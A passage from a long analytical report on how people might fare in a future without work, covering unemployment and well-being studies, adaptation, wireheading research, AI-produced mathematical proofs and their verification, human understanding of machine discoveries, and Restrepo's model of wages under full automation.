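The unemployed people's incomes also rose by about 6 per cent when they retired. After allowing for changes in income, health and family, Hetschko and colleagues found that men with no earlier long spell of unemployment gained 0.41 points compared with men who retired from work. The gain for women in the same position was close to zero. The researchers think unemployed people suffer because they fall short of what society expects of someone their age, and that this expectation affects men more. In a later poster, Hetschko and colleagues reported an even larger gain among people who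 had not chosen when to retire, which makes it less likely that people retired when their lives were already improving.

Their paper also cites British research in which unemployment hurt people less in regions with higher unemployment. If this pattern held even when nobody had a job, people in the scenario would escape much of the shame of being out of work. Writing for VoxEU, the same economists attributed most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment to lost identity.

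But a retired man of 61 has usually worked for decades, and other people may respect him for it. His contentment is weak evidence of how content a woman of 20 would be if she never had a job and had another sixty or eighty years to fill. Even among the retired, those who had been unemployed remained about 0.7 points less satisfied than those who had worked, though they were also poorer, less healthy and less educated.

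A hedonist would care more about how people feel during the day than about how they rate their lives. By that measure, unemployment looks less harmful. Hetschko and colleagues describe an earlier study in which long-term unemployed people had about as many good and bad feelings over a day as people with jobs. The unemployed people felt sadder than workers during similar activities, but they spent their time on more enjoyable ones.

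Suppose a worker is awake for 16 hours and rates her eight hours of work at 2 for pleasantness and her eight hours of leisure at 5, an average of 3.5. An unemployed woman who rates all 16 of her hours at 3.5 enjoys her leisure less but has an equally pleasant day. If asked how her life is going, she may still say badly, because the question prompts her to compare it with the life she hoped for. A hedonist would then say she is mistaken about how well off she is, whereas a desire theorist could accept her answer.

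### One day's work a week

If people need some work, they may not need much. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues followed 84,993 people of working age in the United Kingdom between 2009 and 2018. They compared each person's mental health in years with and without a job, so lasting differences between people couldn't distort the result. They measured mental health with a questionnaire about symptoms such as anxiety and poor sleep, which they scored from 0 to 36, with higher scores meaning better health.

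Men who went from unemployment to a job of eight hours a week or less gained 1.11 points on average, compared with 1.78 for men who went into a job of 36 to 40 hours. For women the gains were 0.93 and 1.16. The 1.11 figure is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2. But the study found no clear advantage for any particular number of hours, and concluded that about one day a week is enough for most people.

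Some groups didn't fit the pattern. Men who had been neither working nor looking for work, often because of illness, showed no clear improvement until they worked more than 32 hours a week. Women's life satisfaction rose clearly only when they worked 20 to 24 hours. Kamerāde and colleagues suspected that British benefit rules, which change at 16 hours, caused some of these irregularities. They also measured changes over only about a year, and people may get used to short hours or tire of them.

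The researchers recommend sharing the remaining work among everyone, much as Keynes did with his three-hour shifts. This would be sensible in a society with a little work left, but the scenario has none, so the jobs would have to be artificial. If eight hours' work helps because it gets people out of the house and among others, an artificial job might do nearly as well. If it helps because somebody needs the work done, an artificial job might not help at all. And if it helps mainly by sparing people the stigma of unemployment, nobody in the scenario would need a job.

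Wang, Kamerāde and colleagues (2021), in *What matters more for employees' mental health*, used a 2015 European survey and found that working hours had hardly any connection with mental health, while job quality mattered more. A review of European trials, *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, found that cutting the working week to 30 or 35 hours without cutting pay tended to improve health, though it called for stronger evidence. This supports shorter working weeks, but people who like working less might not like having no work at all.

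### Money without work

Lottery winners come closer to the scenario in one respect, because they become richer without earning the money. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Because winnings were random, they could compare large winners with otherwise similar players who had won little or nothing. They published their methods before they saw the answers, so they could not choose the analysis that gave the most striking result.

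Each $100,000 won raised satisfaction with life by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. By this estimate, a prize of $400,000 would raise it by nearly 0.3 points. The effect was no weaker among people who had won longer ago. Most of the effect seemed to come from winners' satisfaction with their finances.

The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller, and Lindqvist and colleagues couldn't rule out that they were zero. So the lottery winners thought their lives were going better, but their feelings may have changed very little. The German unemployed also differed from other people more in how they judged their lives than in how they felt. They thought their lives were going worse, although their days were about as pleasant as other people's.

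Most of the winners also kept working. They cut their hours only modestly, and few could have afforded to stop for good. The typical household in the study had about $47,000 a year to spend, so even $400,000 would last less than nine years. The winners had become richer than their neighbours, but in the scenario everyone would become richer together, so nobody would gain that advantage.

The American non-profit OpenResearch tested a regular income instead of a single prize. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Those who got $1,000 worked one to two hours less a week and spent more time on leisure. They felt less stressed in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second. They had good reason to keep their jobs, because they knew the payments would end and $1,000 a month isn't enough to live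 on in most of the United States. The trial is therefore better evidence about a modest supplement to wages than about life without wages.

### Meaning in rich and poor countries

None of these studies measured whether people found their lives meaningful. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener did so in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations* (2014), using a Gallup poll of 132 countries. People in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Religion accounted for much of the difference, since people in poorer countries were more religious.

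This is only limited evidence that comfort drains life of meaning, because most adults in the rich countries polled had jobs. If religion explains the difference, people might keep their sense of meaning in a comfortable future as long as they kept their faith, or something that did the same for them. The poll also recorded only whether people *felt* that their lives had meaning, and they could be wrong about that on theories such as Metz's, which require a life to produce something of value.

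### Getting used to good fortune

People tend to get used to changes in their lives, including good ones. Psychologists call this adaptation. It could undermine the hedonist case for the scenario, because someone who moves from a hard life to a comfortable one may soon feel much as she did before.

Suppose a woman of 30 moves into this future and at first feels 1 unit a year better. Over the next 50 years, a constant gain would add up to 50 units, but one that halved every five years would add up to only about 7. Her grandchildren, who had never known anything else, might not feel the gain at all.

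Hetschko and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adaptation. In hedonic adaptation, a person's feelings fade because the same thing affects her less strongly or because she stops paying attention to it. In aspiration adaptation, she raises or lowers her standard for a satisfactory life. A man who moves into a large house may stop noticing the garden, and may also start to think that a decent house needs a swimming pool.

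The Swedish winners remained more satisfied for many years, so their aspirations don't seem to have risen enough to cancel their gain. The survey is less informative about their feelings because it began five years after the most recent prizes. We can't tell from it whether winners were never much happier, or were happier for a year or two and then got used to the money.

People also adapt, at least partly, to losses such as disability or the death of a husband or wife, so they might get used to not being needed. But adaptation is often incomplete, and in the German figures people seem to keep rating their lives lower for as long as they are unemployed. If people adapt to comfort faster than to not being needed, they could end up worse off, even though the comfort at first seemed to outweigh the loss.

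Freedom from illness and pain may be a more reliable gain than extra luxuries. Someone may stop noticing that her food is delicious, but if machines cure her migraines, she is spared every later attack even if she no longer feels grateful.

### Levers, drugs and electrodes

Wireheading might avoid adaptation by acting directly on the brain. The idea goes back to James Olds and Peter Milner, who in 1954 put electrodes into the brains of rats and let them press a lever to give themselves a pulse of current. When the electrode was in certain places, the rats pressed the lever again and again.

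Olds and Milner never measured whether their rats would starve, because they killed the rats to examine their brains. In an experiment from the 1960s, rats neglected food for stimulation and lost weight, but those researchers also needed the rats alive at the end. People often say that Olds and Milner's rats went on pressing until they starved. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) repeats this story in its introduction but corrects it later.

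The better evidence of animals killing themselves comes from drug studies. In a 1976 study, monkeys could inject themselves with stimulants almost without limit. Most of those given cocaine or amphetamines died in less than five days, but three of the five given a weaker stimulant survived the month-long experiment. So whether unlimited access to a reward kills depends a great deal on what the reward is.

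Portenoy and colleagues, in a 1986 report quoted by Turchin and Denkenberger, also described a woman who could stimulate her own brain through an electrode implanted to relieve severe chronic pain. She found that it also produced erotic sensations. She began to use it all day, neglected her family and stopped washing. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and tampered with the device to make it stronger. Sometimes she begged her family to limit her use of it, then demanded it back. After two years of this she was having anxiety attacks and did almost nothing else.

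Her case shows that someone can use a device constantly without seeming to have a pleasant life. It can't show what a better device would do, because she was one patient, already in severe pain, and the electrode wasn't designed to give pleasure. It never brought her to orgasm, however high she turned it.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that the brain has one system for wanting a reward and another for liking it. The two usually work together, so people want the cake they will enjoy, but either can operate without the other.

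Berridge studied liking in rats by watching their faces. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, much as a human baby does. When researchers destroyed nearly all of the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but they licked their lips as before when someone put sugar in their mouths. They had apparently stopped wanting food but still liked it. Raising dopamine makes animals work harder for a sweet taste without appearing to enjoy it more.

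An animal that presses a lever thousands of times therefore shows that it wants the next pulse of current, but not that it enjoys the pulse. The woman with the electrode may likewise have felt an urge to turn the dial that was much stronger than the pleasure she got from turning it.

A hedonist who hopes to make people happy by technical means would have to measure enjoyment separately from use, perhaps by asking people at random moments how they felt, as Crisp proposed. Engineers who tested a pleasure device by counting how often people used it could end up with one that people couldn't stop using but hardly enjoyed.

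It also matters which account of pleasure the hedonist accepts. The woman seemed to want the stimulation, so on a crude version of Crisp's 2003 account, which defines pleasure by wanting, she was feeling a great deal of pleasure. Crisp could reply that an urge to press a button isn't the kind of wanting he meant, and her pleas to her family support that reply. His later account, which defines pleasure by the feeling of enjoyment, avoids the problem more easily because that feeling can be weak while the urge is strong.

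### Raising the set point

Even real liking might fade if the brain adjusted to it. Turchin and Denkenberger think this is less of a problem for electrical stimulation than for drugs, because drugs lose some of their power as the body builds up tolerance, whereas current acts on the neurons directly. But they cite no measurements of how much pleasure anyone got from an electrode over many years. They also warn that intense stimulation can leave people less able to enjoy anything else.

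An alternative is to change the level to which people's moods return. Lighting a fire in an air-conditioned room makes the air conditioner work harder to cool it, so changing the thermostat setting is a more effective way to warm the room. Pearce's gradients of well-being rely on changing the level of mood in this way.

If engineers could do this, adaptation would no longer be an objection, because people would adapt back to a state they enjoyed. There isn't yet enough evidence to know whether they could. In trials of deep brain stimulation, which delivers current through implanted electrodes, some severely depressed patients improved. But raising a depressed person's mood to normal may be much easier than keeping a healthy person's mood far above it. Turchin and Denkenberger also mention experiments in which depressed people stimulated themselves only while they felt depressed. That suggests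 that not everyone with an electrode uses it compulsively, but it isn't evidence that stimulation can produce lasting bliss.

The operation is also dangerous. About 3 per cent of patients have bleeding in the brain, and another 3 to 5 per cent get an infection that requires more surgery. A desperate patient might accept those risks, but it would be strange for someone already comfortable to take them just to enjoy life slightly more. Safer methods might make that choice more reasonable.

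A higher set point would prevent hedonic adaptation but not necessarily rising expectations. A woman who felt wonderful every morning could still come to expect more from her life and be dissatisfied with it. This would hardly matter to a hedonist, but it could matter a great deal to a desire theorist, unless the engineers adjusted the woman's ambitions too.

### Whether wireheading could weaken a civilisation

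Turchin and Denkenberger worry more that wireheading would please people too much than that it would fail to please them. They argue that people with cheap access to intense pleasure might stop working, having children and looking after themselves. They expect mass unemployment and a basic income to increase demand for wireheading, because people with little to do would look for inexpensive pleasures.

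Societies have survived alcohol, opium and tobacco, usually because the harm spread slowly enough for people to respond. Turchin and Denkenberger fear a method of producing pleasure that spreads too fast for that. The most dangerous kind would need little more than instructions, such as a new setting for a brain implant that people already had. It would seem harmless at first, tempt people to increase the dose, and give them a reason to share it with their friends. In 2018 they thought an explosion of such technologies could come within 10 to 30 years.

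The paper claims that wireheading could contribute to a collapse that also had other causes, but that pleasure alone is very unlikely to end humanity. Most people today avoid heroin even though they could get it, and people who enjoy many different things are less likely to give themselves up to one.

Part of their argument doesn't apply to the scenario. If machines grow the food and repair the power stations, farmers can become wireheads without anyone going hungry. Machines could also feed and wash people who neglected themselves. The most serious remaining danger is that people would have too few children.

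Suppose that 90 per cent of a population of 8 billion took up wireheading and had one child per couple, while the other 10 per cent refused and had three. If children always made the same choice as their parents, and we count only one generation at a time, the population would fall to 3.6 billion after two generations. But it would be back up to 6.3 billion after five, and nearly everyone alive would descend from those who refused. Turchin and Denkenberger likewise say that natural selection would probably favour people who resist such pleasures, though they doubt it would have enough time.

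The recovery depends on children making the same choice about wireheading as their parents. If 90 per cent of every new generation took it up, whatever their parents had done, the average couple would have 1.2 children. The population would shrink by 40 per cent in each generation, from 8 billion to about 620 million after five. A machine that made having children effortless could prevent this, but somebody would still have to want the children, or the machines would have to decide to have them on people's behalf.

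## How far machines can take over research, and what people could still understand

Research involves choosing questions, forming hypotheses, running experiments, proving theorems and checking the results. By November 2026, AI companies were publishing proofs faster than mathematicians could read them, but machines had done much less to replace people in choosing questions and running experiments.

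### Proving theorems

In May 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a model's disproof of a geometry conjecture posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August, and by 21 September the company claimed in its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that this model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

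On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model. They covered 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

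The model didn't solve every problem it was given. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company judged significant. If each of the 372 groups of papers answers one problem, OpenAI published answers to about 9 per cent of them. The model's true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI may have left out minor results, or lower, because some of the published proofs may be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell what kind of mathematics it is bad at.

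OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, thinks people should treat the claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 160 years. Experts were still assessing the claim at the end of the month, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026).

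### Checking the proofs

The strictest check on a proof uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer tests whether every step follows from earlier ones. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's October release had a Lean version. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, that is about 156 results.

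The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. It also revised fourteen others. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Engadget wrote that the independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI had confirmed the results, while International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them.

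Passing the Lean check isn't enough either. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement written in it, which may not be the statement people care about. Suppose a student wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but her code covers only even numbers below 100. Lean will accept her proof, but the full conjecture will still be unproven.

Anders Hansen and his team at Cambridge found a less serious mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how liquids and gases flow. The Lean code doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

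Lean also can't check whether an idea is new. Specialists who read the August results found that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, according to Scientific American.

People therefore still do some of the checking. In October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve certain puzzles. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists agreed to examine the disproof, two of whom had helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. OpenAI withheld a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so other experts couldn't check it.

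Machines could take over much of this work as they get better at translating proofs into code. The hardest part to hand over may be deciding whether the code expresses what people meant to ask.

### Choosing questions and forming hypotheses

In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi distinguishes machines that carry out a task from machines that help decide which tasks are worth doing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, belongs to the first kind, because people had already decided they wanted to know those shapes.

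One system of the second kind, SciMuse, uses a language model to suggest research ideas. Its developers asked 110 research group leaders in Germany's Max Planck Society to rate how interesting 4,400 of its ideas were, on a scale of 1 to 5. Nearly a quarter scored 4 or 5, and 394 (9 per cent) scored 5. An interesting idea can still be false or lead nowhere. Mario Krenn, who co-developed SciMuse, and the philosopher Heather Champion write that nobody can yet explain what makes an idea interesting, even with thousands of these ratings to study (2026, in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*).

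Google's "AI co-scientist" has had some success in generating hypotheses. Researchers at Imperial College London asked it how certain genes move between bacteria, and its highest-ranked answer matched a mechanism they had already confirmed in unpublished experiments. But the researchers chose the question, and they knew it was a good one because they had spent time answering it in the laboratory.

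OpenAI's model may even have chosen some of its own questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at the company would have thought of certain problems in the October release, because the problems were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when a journalist asked about this.

Other systems are designed to predict which topics scientists will take up next. These systems learn from published papers, which leave out many ideas that researchers considered and dropped. Khosrowi points out that scientists may benefit most from hearing about a promising idea they were unlikely to pursue. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If a system forecasts a boom in battery research and funding agencies fund more of it in response, the boom will happen even if the money would have done more good elsewhere.

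### Experiments and whole projects

Krenn and Champion describe programs that have designed physics experiments no physicist had thought of, and laboratories have since carried out many of them. But a program that can design an experiment is still a long way from one that can build the equipment, notice a loose cable and decide whether to believe the reading.

It can also be hard to tell how much a machine contributed to a laboratory discovery. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, much of the work was done before Claude began.

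Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Experiments in AI research are usually computer programs, so the agents didn't need a physical laboratory. They received research questions from unpublished papers and did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both resulting studies.

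Two projects are a very small sample, and OpenAI began training the model behind its October proofs only the following month. But the contrast with mathematics makes sense. A proof either works or doesn't, so a developer can train a model by rewarding proofs that pass the check. It takes judgement to decide whether a study asks the right question and supports its conclusion, and no program can settle that the way Lean checks a proof.

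### What would slow the machines down

Faster thinking speeds up only the part of research that consists of thinking. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with four years of reading, planning and analysis and six years of waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. A machine that thinks a hundred times faster would cut the four years to about two weeks, but the drug would still take just over six years. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

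1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

In this case p is 0.4 and s is 100, so the project goes about 1.66 times as fast. Even a machine that thought infinitely fast would only raise that to 1.67.

Machines could avoid some of the waiting by running many trials at once or by simulating the body. But a simulation is only useful if it is accurate, and checking that takes experiments. Finding out whether a drug causes cancer after twenty years, for example, eventually requires waiting twenty years.

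Equipment and materials can be scarce too. Krenn and his colleagues used AI to find more than a dozen designs for gravitational wave detectors, which pick up tiny ripples in space. In theory the designs are more sensitive than existing ones, but building a detector is a huge undertaking, and hundreds of people have worked on the existing designs over the last twenty to thirty years. Stent's worry that physics would become too expensive applies to research by machines too, although machines might make the equipment cheaper to build.

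Even so, people would not have to do the research. Slow experiments would delay discoveries, but a robot can wait six years for a result as easily as a professor can. Medicine is a partial exception, because new drugs have to be tested on people. People might then contribute to science mainly as volunteers in trials, which is useful to others but very different from a biologist's career in research.

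The need to judge which questions are worth asking limits machines in a different way. Part of this judgement is a skill, such as seeing which problem will lead to many others, and machines may acquire it. The rest depends on what people value. Better predictions could not settle a choice between a treatment for a rare childhood disease and a telescope to study the early universe. For this reason, Krenn and Champion expect people to keep setting the broad directions of research and dividing up the resources. In the full scenario, people would have given up that role too, but by choice and not because machines had worked out the correct priorities.

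### Whether a machine can make a discovery

In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman reject the view of some philosophers that present AI systems can't discover anything, however many useful results they produce. They begin with two finds. In 1974, farmers digging a well in China struck pieces of the Terracotta Army, the buried clay soldiers of the first emperor. In 2004, palaeontologists in the Canadian Arctic found *Tiktaalik*, a fossil fish with a neck and strong ribs, after years of looking for such a link between fish and land animals. Most people would say the palaeontologists made a scientific discovery and the farmers didn't.

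The usual explanation is that the palaeontologists had mental abilities that the farmers lacked. They were competent in the field, knew the strengths and weaknesses of their own methods, and had a broad knowledge of evolution, geology and anatomy. On this view, AI systems are more like the farmers. An AI system's answers may be right, but nobody can show that they come from real competence rather than accidental patterns in the training data.

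Duede and Friedman reply with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who discovered pulsars in 1967 as a second-year doctoral student. She noticed an odd, regular signal in the output of a new radio telescope. She couldn't explain it and didn't know whether it mattered, but she kept recording it and showed it to her supervisor. She understood what she had found only later. If discovery required expert competence at the time, we would have to say she didn't discover pulsars, which seems absurd.

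Duede and Friedman propose that to make a discovery is to reveal a gap in knowledge or to cross one. Bell Burnell revealed a gap when she found a signal that nobody could explain, and palaeontologists crossed one when they found a fossil that they knew was missing. Machines can do both, but Duede and Friedman don't conclude that a machine is a scientist or should win prizes.

A critic could answer that Bell Burnell had some competence, since she knew the telescope well enough to see that this signal was different and worth following. That answer keeps the competence requirement by lowering it, so a machine might meet it too.

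This debate matters less to the scenario than it might seem, because a cure works whether or not we call it a discovery. But Duede and Friedman's argument has an uncomfortable consequence. If a discoverer needn't understand what it has discovered, machines could fill science with discoveries that work, and use them to make more, without any person or machine knowing why they work. Bell Burnell, by contrast, came to understand her signal because people around her wanted to know what it was.

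### Knowing that something is true and knowing why

Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. It would transform technology, but they think scientists would still be dissatisfied without knowing how it reached its predictions.

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks suggest that a scientist understands something if she has a theory of it that lets her see roughly what will follow without doing the full calculation. For example, a cook who understands steam can tell you that a sealed pot is more likely to burst if you turn up the heat, and that a small hole in the lid will help. Someone who has only memorised a table of temperatures and pressures can tell you the pressure at each temperature listed, but may not know what the hole would do.

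The test doesn't mention human minds, so a machine could pass it. It also explains why understanding is useful as well as satisfying, since someone who understands a subject can deal with cases nobody has worked out for them.

Krenn's group took weeks to work out why one computer-designed method of linking particles of light succeeded, but then had a new idea in physics to use elsewhere. They later wrote a program called Theseus, which draws its designs as simple graphs and removes everything unnecessary. When Theseus solved a problem for one kind of quantum system, the researchers saw at once why the solution worked and extended it to more complicated systems. With the gravitational wave detectors, they could confirm by calculation that the designs should work, but after half a year of analysis they still couldn't say why.

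Mathematicians have had similar experiences with the new proofs. Vedomosti describes Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, who found in October that one of OpenAI's proofs bore directly on his research. The proof simplified his work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood it. Marcus du Sautoy was happier, because AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years. He thought he would otherwise have died without knowing the answer.

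Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on one in the Guardian, contrasts two cases. In July Alpöge used AI to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra. Mathematicians quickly understood it and realised they had been approaching the problem the wrong way. A month later there was enormous progress on Hadamard matrices, grids of numbers with a special kind of balance, but the result gave no clue to how anyone could have arrived at it.

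### Whether the difficulty would last

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, or about 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read a page every ten minutes, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 21 years. Five hundred mathematicians could divide it and finish in about ten working days, but each would have read only 500 pages, and none would know how the whole argument fitted together.

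The proof's length alone doesn't show that people can't understand the argument. Lean code spells out tiny steps that a human author would skip, so there may be a much shorter explanation. Ana Caraiani, Kim's supervisor, calls the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that mathematicians had already built. If she is right, specialists already know many of its parts.

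Some of the October papers were hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted certain manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, said that the ideas were hard to find in the AI proofs she had examined, and that developers train models to find answers, not to help people understand them. Both problems may be temporary. OpenAI has promised clearer papers and money for workshops on the major results, and a company could train a model to explain as well as to prove.

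But some truths may have no short explanation. Theseus worked because its designs became simple once the program removed the unnecessary parts. A detector might instead depend on a thousand small interactions, none of which matters much by itself. Even a perfectly honest and patient machine could then give only a simplified account, which might leave out the reason the detector works. The failure to understand Krenn's detectors after six months doesn't show whether they have a short explanation.

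In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he is sure that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results would find new uses for them, which gives people a practical reason to keep trying to understand them. He acknowledges that people could leave this work to AI too. In the scenario they would have done so, so the practical reason would disappear and people would seek understanding only because they wanted it.

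### Crumbs from the table

Ted Chiang's one-page story *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, which *Nature* published in 2000, imagines a future in which genetically modified "metahumans" with far more powerful brains have taken over science. No ordinary human has submitted original research for publication in twenty-five years. Some human scientists have left the field, and the rest interpret the metahumans' work.

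Krenn and Champion believe that science is on the verge of such a world. The interpreters in the story still do difficult work that benefits other people, so it could count as an achievement on Bradford's theory. But they will always be behind, and they can't be sure that the parts they understand are the important ones. Chiang's narrator takes comfort in the thought that ordinary humans invented the technology that made metahumans possible, and that those inventors "were no smarter than we". That gives people a reason to be proud of their ancestors, but it doesn't help them understand new discoveries.

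To avoid this future, Krenn and Champion want developers to build a "Teacher AI" that would explain discoveries at a level people could follow, answer their questions, draw diagrams and set exercises to check their understanding. They compare this to how people learn from one another, by talking rather than by examining each other's brains.

If such a teacher worked well, the interpreters would lose their jobs too, because the machine could explain things better than they could. People would understand more but contribute less. Krenn and Champion themselves wonder what would motivate scientists who had gone from explorers to students.

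### What Go and chess players have learned

Games provide the best evidence so far that people can learn from machines that are better than they are. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the move the program would have made. Players made clearly better decisions after programs such as AlphaGo surpassed them in 2016. They also played more moves that had never appeared in earlier games, and these new moves were better than the new moves players made before 2016.

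It is less clear how much the players understood. Some may have memorised the openings that the programs play most often, and a move that is new to professional play could still have been copied from a program at home. A player who has only memorised a move will struggle as soon as her opponent does something unexpected.

Schut and colleagues tested learning more directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025). They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that seemed to represent chess ideas, and kept those that another program could learn and that didn't appear in human games. They chose positions to illustrate each idea and showed them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters got better at finding the right move in new positions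 that used the same ideas.

This comes closer to de Regt and Dieks's test, because the grandmasters were applying an idea to positions they hadn't seen before. But only four players took part, and no comparison group spent the same time on ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Schut and colleagues had also thrown out the ideas that the second program couldn't learn. The study is therefore good evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but it doesn't show whether they can learn most of them or only a small part.

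World champions are about the best chess students anyone could find, and chess is an unusually easy subject for a machine to teach. The rules never change, the whole position is visible on a board of 64 squares, and a program can check at once whether an answer is good. A biologist trying to learn a machine's theory of ageing would have to keep far more in mind and might wait years to find out whether she had understood it.

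Unlike the grandmasters and the biologist, most people already take nearly all of science on trust. Few people who know that the stars shine by nuclear fusion could explain why fusion releases energy. In the scenario they would have decades of free time and perhaps a teacher who never lost patience, so many could understand far more than they do now. The people most likely to lose understanding are the few thousand at the front of each field, who are used to being able to follow everything anyone in it knows.

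## Whether the comfort would reach everyone and last

People can live well without following the latest science, but not without an income. Most families now live on somebody's wages, or on pensions and benefits that governments pay largely out of taxes on workers. If machines did all the research and production, people would need some other claim on what the machines made.

### What a person's work would be worth

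The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if computers, and the robots they control, could do every kind of work. Suppose an accountant earns 60,000 dollars a year, and a machine can now do her job with computing power that costs 40,000. Her employer will no longer pay her more than 40,000, because the machine would be cheaper. She can look for another job, but machines can do the other jobs too. She will earn most in the job where a machine would need the most computing power to replace her. Even there, her wage can't rise above

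A × C

where C is the computing power that would replace her, and A is the value of what one unit of computing power could produce elsewhere in the economy.

This limit on pay is above zero because computing power used for accounting can't also be used to design bridges, so a person who does the accounts frees some of it for bridges. But if engineers halved the computing power that accounting takes, and improved nothing else, the limit on an accountant's pay would fall by about half.

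Economists often point out that a poor country can trade with one that is better at everything, by specialising in whatever it does least badly. People might find work in the same way in an economy full of machines. Restrepo agrees that they could still have jobs, but not that their pay would keep rising. He calls work "bottleneck" work if it must expand for the economy to keep growing, as producing energy and food probably must. Computers can multiply much faster than people, so any bottleneck work that only people did would hold back the rest of the economy. Machines therefore end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, and their cost then limits what people can charge for it.

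Restrepo thinks people might permanently keep other jobs, such as waiting tables or performing live, because the economy can grow without more of them. But a waiter couldn't charge more than a robot waiter would cost.

Wages could then stay the same while the economy grew enormously. World output in 2026 is about 126 trillion dollars, according to the April projections in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Suppose workers get 60 per cent of it, or 76 trillion. If output grew to 1,150 trillion and total wages stayed at 76 trillion, workers' share would fall to less than 7 per cent. Most of the rest would go to the owners of computing power.

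Restrepo's most hopeful result is that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AI. If they weren't, workers could do better by moving to a zone without AI and producing what they used to. But this applies to workers as a group. An accountant's own wage could fall quickly if machines suddenly acquired the last of her skills.

### The assumptions behind the result

Wages have an upper limit as long as machines can do the work at some finite cost and employers are free to use them. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that machines can replace athletes at any cost, because people watch sport to see other people struggle. They add that this matters little to Restrepo's account of growth, because growth can continue even if some jobs are never automated. A few footballers could earn more than the limit, but they couldn't support everybody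 else.

Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero only if computing power also keeps growing without end. Thompson and colleagues show that yearly improvement in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. The specialised chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. By the figures Restrepo uses, the world's computers together perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain performs at least 10¹⁶, so 8.2 billion brains still perform more than 80,000 times as many operations as the computers. This comparison is very rough, because a machine may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

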